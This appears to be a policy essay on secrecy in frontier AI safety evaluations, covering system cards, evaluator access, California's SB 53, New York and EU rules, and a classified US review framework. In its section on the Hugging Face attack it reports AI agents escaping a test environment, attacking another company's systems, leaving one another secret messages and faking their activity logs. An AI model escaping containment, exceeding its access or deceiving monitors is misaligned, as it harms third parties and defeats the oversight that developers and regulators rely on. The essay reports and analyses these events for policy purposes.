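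Uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The Forum also recommends keeping their detailed methods private or within trusted networks. That default would have kept the Active Site trial's plans and analysis code unpublished, but they were released after a case-by-case decision, which let outsiders examine the trial's design.

The harm test takes more time, though. At five minutes each, a specialist would need 200 hours to read 2,400 prompts. An evaluator might reasonably treat the prompts as a class and spend her time on the methods and safeguards, where judging a few pages could give readers much more information.

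### What readers of a system card have to guess

Anthropic published the scores and the baseline, and disclosed that some tests used a version of the model without safeguards. It also published the scales that experts used to rate the model's help with planning attacks. For a test of whether the model could get dangerous DNA past companies' order screening, it reported success on one of ten pathogens but did not name the pathogen. These choices about what to publish and what to withhold are sensible under either categorical or case-by-case exemptions.

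In the card, Anthropic explains that it plans to drop the DNA test because the scores may be weak evidence of whether the designs would work. Its account of the virology tasks refers readers to earlier cards for fuller descriptions, but doesn't list the details Anthropic withholds or explain why. A reader can't tell whether the prompts are absent because they are dangerous, because later models might train on them, or because they belong to the companies that helped write them.

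Anthropic does not explain why the chemistry experts disagreed. Two thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero. The third expert may have chosen a harder scenario or used the model badly, but readers would probably need hazardous details to find out which.

Anthropic's risk reports, which cover all its models together, contain visible redactions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe the company's policy of keeping redactions to a minimum and giving outside reviewers private versions. They also note that key sections of the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, remained redacted. A visible redaction is better than a silent omission because readers know where to ask questions. Giving a reason for each redaction would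 be better still, but few system cards seem to explain each item they withhold.

Comparing companies' reports can help readers judge an omission. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. If one developer can safely publish a kind of detail, danger alone is a weaker reason for its competitors to omit it, though what is safe to publish may change as models improve.

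### Safety claims that outsiders can't check

If a developer withholds the prompts and methods it used in a test, other researchers can't repeat the test or check it for mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the result an "evidential inversion" because the most important claims about AI safety often come with the least evidence that others can check, whereas most machine-learning research requires more such evidence for more important claims.

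They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list their safety claims and limit each claim according to who can examine the evidence. They don't want anyone to publish dangerous material.

| Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone | As much as the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel, which publishes its opinion | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
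| Nobody outside | Background only, not a conclusion that the model is safe to release |

In an invented example, authors claim that a model falls below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A panel reads the prompts and accepts the claim with three caveats. The AI system that graded the answers disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time, nobody tested the model as an agent with tools, and nobody checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test. The public learns about these weaknesses without seeing the prompts.

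This proposal would require AI developers and evaluators to weaken a conclusion if nobody else could see the evidence for it. Exemptions in freedom-of-information law generally impose no such requirement, so an agency can withhold a report and still rely on its conclusion. The requirement would help even when outsiders couldn't tell whether the secrecy was justified.

The proposal's main limitation is how little it would cover. Developers make many of their safety claims in system cards, which conferences don't review. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to want the prestige of peer review, but a company unwilling to show its evidence could publish elsewhere. The first panel would also handle at most five papers per conference, which would take an estimated 200 to 300 hours in total.

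### Showing the evidence to vetted outsiders

Independent evaluators can check evidence that isn't public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about safeguards | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the answers | A list of the safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
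| 2 | See some internal signals and train the model further | Filter thresholds and measured performance | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Direct access to the filters | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the results |

At the second level, an evaluator could see the filter thresholds that both the tiers and a harm test would probably keep from the public. She could then check whether the filters work as well as the developer claims.

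Evaluators with wider access could leak a filter's weaknesses, misuse a model that has no safeguards, or carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, access logs and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators often get much less access than they need. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The independent evaluator METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

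In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report using non-public information and found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how people at the company used the model, partly because of the sample size, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

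This is good evidence that vetted outsiders can improve on a developer's account, although it concerned automated research, not biology. The September system card has a section on external testing for automated research but none for chemical and biological risks. Outside experts took part in the chemical and biological tests, but Anthropic made the judgement. Independent checks may be uncommon in published research too. None of the ten AI alignment papers Navaie examined cited an independent replication, an audit or an attempt by outsiders to break its central claim. The sample was small and he graded it alone, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be well above zero.

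### When secrecy is also good for business

A developer often has two reasons to withhold a fact. Suppose its filter misses one dangerous request in twenty. Publishing that figure might encourage attackers and would worry customers. The developer could truthfully say it withheld the figure because of attackers, without mentioning customers.

The Forum's tiers make training data private because of misuse, commercial sensitivity and attention hazards together, so a developer doesn't have to say which reason applies. A harm test would at least require the developer to identify the danger, but the developer would still decide for itself whether the test was met.

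Evidence is limited on how often commercial motives determine what companies leave out. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay that is openly speculative in places, suggests that a company might hide a safety technique because it doesn't want to pay to use it, or avoid publishing a problem that it can't yet solve. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described pushback there against research that drew attention to existential risks. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its work relevant to those risks. The essay suggests that most safety research probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

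A company's own safety staff are poorly placed to settle such questions because the company benefits from the secrecy. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they may hesitate to criticise a developer that can refuse them access next time, though METR published its criticism despite this risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude from their panel any academic funded by a leading AI developer in the previous two years, and any member of an evaluation group that gets most of its money from one developer. These rules don't address evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

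A legal duty could reduce that dependence. Anthropic (2026) itself proposed in June that governments require developers to hire external evaluators and disclose the results. It would matter who chose the evaluator, because a company required to hire one could still look for a lenient one. California requires developers to justify their redactions, but they write the justifications themselves, so this doesn't solve the problem.

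Evaluators could also use their existing access to read what a developer has withheld and publish, for each kind of material, whether they would have withheld it on safety grounds alone. For the filter that misses one request in twenty, an evaluator might agree to keep the examples secret but see no safety reason to hide the failure rate.

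## Secrecy provisions in the California, New York and European AI laws

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required developers to publish some information about their models, though they still choose most of what they publish. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenues exceed $500 million a year. It has a case-by-case exemption for documents that companies publish and a categorical exemption for reports that companies and their employees send to the state.

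### Redactions that companies must explain

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and, whenever it releases a new model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" listed interests, such as trade secrets or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must "retain the unredacted information for five years".

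This test is fairly strict on paper. The redaction must be necessary, and the explanation works like an entry in a Vaughn index that readers can see without suing. But the company doesn't have to send the original to the state, so officials see the same redacted version as the public unless they demand more. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the law gives readers no way to appeal a redaction they doubt. It also has no public-interest override, even for trade secrets unrelated to danger.

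A company can also leave information out without redacting it, because the law requires only summaries. A developer that omits an unfavorable test from a summary has made no redaction to justify. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits such omissions somewhat, but it doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Three kinds of report the public can't request

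Three kinds of report "are exempt from the California Public Records Act", according to the codified section that Counsel Stack reproduces. Companies send two of them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES): incident reports and summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a portal for submitting both confidentially. In the third kind, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents tell the Attorney General about a danger or a breach of the law.

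| Report | Can the public request it? | Does the law name other officials who may receive it? | Does it feed into an annual report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No | No | No |
| Employee's report | No | Yes | Yes |

California's constitution requires legislators to give a reason when they limit access to official records. In the AI law, as reproduced on AGORA, they said that publishing details from the reports it exempts might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That is true of some reports, but the exemption covers all of them. The state's incident report form has to ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of an AI model. Most of that would be safe to release, at least once the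 company had dealt with the problem. The categorical exemption makes the most sense for employees' reports, since publishing almost any of them could expose the person who wrote it.

Legislators had considered making large developers publish their internal-use assessments, with the same duty to explain redactions, in a draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July 2025. By September, they had replaced publication with confidential summaries. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists this among several changes they made to address opponents' concerns. In two months the same kind of record had moved from a case-by-case exemption to a categorical one, though the records had probably not become more dangerous. Companies might have redacted the published versions heavily, but readers would have known where the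 gaps were and had some idea why they were there.

This change may matter more than the secrecy of incident reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that developers will often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The published reports cover a model only when the company releases it.

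### Who else can see the reports

The Attorney General or the emergency office "may transmit" incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. This is a form of tiered disclosure that includes a judgement about harm. The clause gives legislators no right to demand a report. It also doesn't mention internal-use summaries, which the emergency office must restrict to staff with "a specific need to know".

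A report that reached a federal agency might become public through FOIA. The California exemption would not protect the agency's copy, because Exemption 3 incorporates only federal secrecy statutes. The agency could still argue that the report was confidential business information under Exemption 4.

From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must also produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both documents go to the Legislature and the Governor and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

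Such a report is hard to make both anonymous and useful, because training a model above the threshold is so expensive that the law covers few companies, and the most serious failures tend to reach the news anyway. If the emergency office wrote that a model under internal testing had attacked another company in July 2026, informed readers would think of OpenAI. Reporting only that there had been one cyber incident would tell readers almost nothing. Rival developers could also guess who had reported what more easily than the public could, because each could rule itself out.

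Withholding a company's name doesn't obviously make anyone safer. The name rarely helps an attacker, particularly after the company has fixed the problem. Leaving it out mainly protects the company's reputation. That might encourage frank reporting, but the Legislature gave a different reason for the secrecy.

### New York's version

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Its provisions for published documents and confidential reports are similar to California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so New York will receive the same narrow set of reports as California, but sooner.

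Under California's law, officials should "strongly consider" the risks before they share a report. New York's wording is slightly looser, so its officials have more freedom to decide how much to share. New York's first annual report isn't due until 2028, so the public might wait a year or more for even an anonymous account of an incident in early 2027.

Arnold and Llerena also criticise states that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. An assessment might describe a worrying development in AI research that never caused a reportable incident. An Illinois state agency could do little on its own with that information, and the federal government would be better placed to act on it.

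### Confidentiality in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep what they obtain confidential. They must do so in a way that protects, in particular:

- trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code
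- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

California's exemption protects named types of report, whereas Article 78 protects these interests. In principle, the Commission could therefore release a harmless incident report, or the harmless parts of a dangerous one. But Article 78 gives the public no right to see anything. A requester would have to rely on the EU's general transparency regulation, and the Commission might invoke a general presumption against disclosure for the whole file. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion improves security, but it might leave nothing for a historian or a parliamentary inquiry to request later.

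Article 78 lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries' regulators under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena hope the United States will use this provision, since the AI Office may hear of problems that American law doesn't require companies to report.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each covered model. They publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to justify each removal. European officials therefore see more than Californian officials, but the public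 is entitled to less than under California's law. Europeans may lose little in the case of frameworks, because they can read the versions companies publish for California.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents built on them escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July. If this was a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI had until early August to report it to California.

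The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
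4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. They didn't physically injure anyone, so only the fourth kind could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for tests as covering what OpenAI was doing. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. Their reading fits the words of the law better. In July, though, they weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and they thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to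 show.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published findings that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The case for reporting was therefore stronger by the end of August than when Snow spoke, although someone would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

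The evidence of deception came from an investigation that OpenAI didn't have to allow. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report only if it already knows the answers to difficult questions about deception and risk, even though the purpose of a report is to help find those answers.

The attack would probably have qualified under the July 2025 draft of the bill, which counted a loss of control if it damaged "rights in money or property". Hugging Face must have spent money responding to the attack. The draft also counted a model's deception of its developer, even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. So legislators narrowed what companies had to report at the same time as they made internal-use assessments secret.

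### What the public learned, and from whom

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, the public couldn't have obtained the report. An annual report in 2027 might have included an anonymous entry about the attack. Since the state decided that the attack fell below the threshold, the public learned nothing about it through SB 53 and had to rely on other sources.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report after it finished a review with outside advisers. Arnold and Llerena listed what else outsiders needed to know, such as how OpenAI had secured the test environment, what instructions the models had received, and whether anything similar had happened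 before.

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. At about the same time, METR and Redwood reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. SB 53 would have required far less detail in an incident report. But OpenAI had limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

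Those limits had little to do with hazardous information. A list of the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed in May would greatly help the public judge whether the company had been careless, and it would be of little use to an attacker, especially after the company had improved its monitoring. The investigators described what the agents did in detail, but because of the limits they left the company's own conduct largely unexamined.

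California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the complaint's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, outsiders knew of at most a third of them. The figures come from OpenAI's opponent, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Still, no document that SB 53 requires companies to publish would have revealed the total.

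Even the Attorney General had trouble getting details. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company disputes that it was secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described an "extensive and transparent effort" that included detailed technical and independent reports, and who said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI may well have been more open than most of its competitors and still not have disclosed most of its incidents.

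Other incidents also became public without SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. KQED noted in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

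### Whether secrecy makes companies more candid

Supporters of confidentiality argue that getting frank reports to the state matters more than letting the public read them. Soon after an incident, the company knows much more about it than any official does, and a useful report might describe a weakness the company hasn't yet fixed. If the company's lawyers expected journalists to read the report, they would probably cut it to the legal minimum, which is very little under SB 53.

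OpenAI's experience gives other developers a reason to be wary of disclosing attacks. After it disclosed the attack, it faced a legislative hearing, a lawsuit and demands from a coalition of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company that hid a similar attack would face none of this unless somebody found out. Arnold and Llerena worry that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They want clear confidentiality rules, and suggest that anonymous, aggregated reports could avoid punishing companies for uncovering problems.

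California doesn't strictly enforce companies' duty to file these reports, so it depends quite heavily on their goodwill. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Legislators cut it from $10 million. Smaller developers must report incidents too, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. This weak enforcement makes it less convincing to object that companies have to file the reports anyway, which is similar to Judge Millett's point about the forms that the FBI filled in for the inspector general.

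Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether it makes companies more candid. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office could publish the number of reports it receives each quarter, probably without discouraging anyone from filing one.

The critics can also point to the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena, who accept the need for confidentiality, write that outside experts were invaluable in analysing it once some facts were public. Many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A confidential report to the emergency office would have reached few of these people, and the office may not have had staff who could think of the same questions.

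OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but now wants the law to go further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August the company asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing. The head of an AI-control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. If California also required companies to report what they found, officials would learn much more about incidents like the one in July. The public would still have no right to read the reports unless legislators also changed the exemption.

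## The classified US review of frontier AI models

The federal government also examines advanced models, sometimes before their release, but has not published its main test or the rules of the review. Both come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cyber capabilities, meaning how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

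### What the order classifies and what it leaves open

The text, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Together they should work roughly as follows:

1. Officials use the benchmark to assess cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
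2. A developer that volunteers can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

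The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as an "early look" at powerful models.

The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. Officials set the threshold as part of that process, so it is probably secret too, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is. The framework must include confidentiality terms, but these cover the access that developers give the government. The order neither classifies the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners or the legal basis for the review, nor requires anyone to publish them.

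Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is a form of tiered disclosure, but the order gives no criteria for who should receive the assessments and doesn't clearly say who decides. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, has read it as leaving the choice to the NSA director, but the sentence about the director seems to concern only which models are covered. The order also doesn't provide for telling the public anything about the results.

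Pre-release testing was fairly private before the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency. It also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, which is a good reason to protect those details.

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but developers may not feel entirely free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework. The department first restored access to Mythos 5 only for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and lifted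 all the controls on 30 June. A company with a new model would probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that agencies had completed the framework on time, but wouldn't describe its contents. The official said of unclassified things, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This implied that the framework was unclassified and that the White House was choosing not to publish it.

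Officials presented the document to invited companies the next day. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September report on the framework's lack of public incident reporting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes a source saying only a handful of companies were in the room, and reports that smaller laboratories worried about the effect on the market.

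Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. An August report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), says the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The framework also states that it doesn't restrict open models after their release.

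Very little of this would help an attacker. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reports that sources defended the secrecy by citing national security and by saying that the document would keep changing. The second defence is weak because an agency can publish a dated version and revise it later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

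Secrecy may also weaken the review. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, some in the industry thought companies that hadn't been at the briefing might not volunteer for the review because they knew too little about it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish the framework.

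### The halt to public evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models for the government and publishing some of the results. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) explains that the Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed it.

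On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, out of concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

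If the report is accurate, the pause was a categorical rule, because it covered all the reviews regardless of content. In a letter of 30 June, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA had an important role and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that businesses had learned from them about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His wording would allow officials to remove dangerous passages and publish the rest.

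CAISI published again in July, at least about Chinese models. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

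Concern about hazard alone does not easily explain these publications. A would-be attacker can learn from the GLM-5.2 assessment that a free model will help develop attacks, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. If CAISI found a similar problem in a closed American model, the developer could fix the safeguards before CAISI published. Officials could reply that the best American models are more capable, so the details of what they can do are more dangerous. That would justify withholding details, but not a summary like the July one of GLM-5.2, which contains few.

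Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to another omission. In a letter of 13 August, published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan to publish such findings "as appropriate". Knowing that a chatbot repeats official talking points about China wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, so the reported reason for the halt can't explain why CAISI left such findings out. Khanna also asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block on assessment reports.

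The GLM-5.2 summary mentions American models only for comparison, and there is no sign that CAISI has published a separate evaluation of an American model since June. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House. CAISI seems to have no public rule for deciding which evaluations to release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Department of Commerce removed a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

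The British institute, by contrast, published an unflattering finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Americans could therefore learn more about how an American model behaved in tests from the British government than from their own.

### Sixty pages, all withheld

On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the terms, the companies involved and the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws.

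ONCD answered that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. None of the four had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued and asked for an order requiring them to respond by the end of the month. Protect Democracy argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that ordinary delays would make the records useless, because each new model would pass through the review before outsiders could examine the rules.

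The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October ONCD refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes ONCD's letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, which covered all four agencies. By then Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories.

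| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the index lists | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | One document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Documents identifying the trusted partners | 27 emails and one letter to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| The legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | One draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
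| GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation | Nothing | 0 | None |

The agencies withheld all 30 records in full and said that the records contained no harmless parts that could reasonably be separated. That is hard to believe in the case of the framework. If Axios described it correctly, it includes a statement that it doesn't restrict open models after release, and nobody could use that statement to attack anything.

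The earliest message about trusted partners in the index dates from five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners for early access before they had finished writing the rules. The records contain no final legal opinion on the government's authority, only a draft order that predates both programmes.

**Exemption 1** protects classified information. ONCD's letter predicted "grave damage to national security" from disclosure, but someone must also have classified the information properly, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted in another case. There are at least three ways in which a framework that seemed unclassified on 3 August could have become a classified record by 30 October:

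- The official was wrong or spoke loosely, and the framework was classified from the start. In that case, officials must have shown it only to company staff with security clearances, or else broken their own rules.
- Someone classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request.
- It repeats parts of the classified benchmark, such as the threshold. Those parts might then be exempt, but the rest wouldn't be exempt for that reason.

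The third explanation would be the most innocent, but the framework probably doesn't contain a precise threshold, because companies that saw it complained that it didn't define which models it covered. Bot Mutiny's account of the index leaves out who classified the document and when. A judge could ask for both facts without learning anything secret.

The classification claim is also awkward for Protect Democracy, which had relied on the August remark and said in its complaint that it did not want classified information. It can still argue that officials classified the framework improperly, but it can't easily ask for the framework if the classification was proper.

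The claim is somewhat stronger for the trusted partners. A foreign intelligence service might try to steal an unreleased model from whichever partner had the worst security, and a list of partners would help it find that partner. But officials sent these messages to private companies. If the messages were classified, the recipients should have had clearances and secure systems.

**Exemption 4**, for confidential business information, is probably the best ground for withholding the partners' names. ONCD says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Companies usually keep such lists private, so the lists probably meet the exemption's definition. However, the government helps choose the partners, and its decision to approve one isn't information a company supplied. Officials could perhaps black out the names and release any conditions or reasons in the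 messages.

**Exemption 5** protects officials' deliberations, communications with the President and legal advice. It fits the draft order well, because officials wrote the draft nine days before Trump signed the final version and it includes discussion with government lawyers. It fits the framework less well. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who made his own FOIA request for the framework, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this are "textbook public records". The protection for presidential communications might still apply, because it doesn't depend only on whether a document is a draft. But officials had already shown the framework to several companies, so they could hardly argue that its contents had to stay between the President and his advisers.

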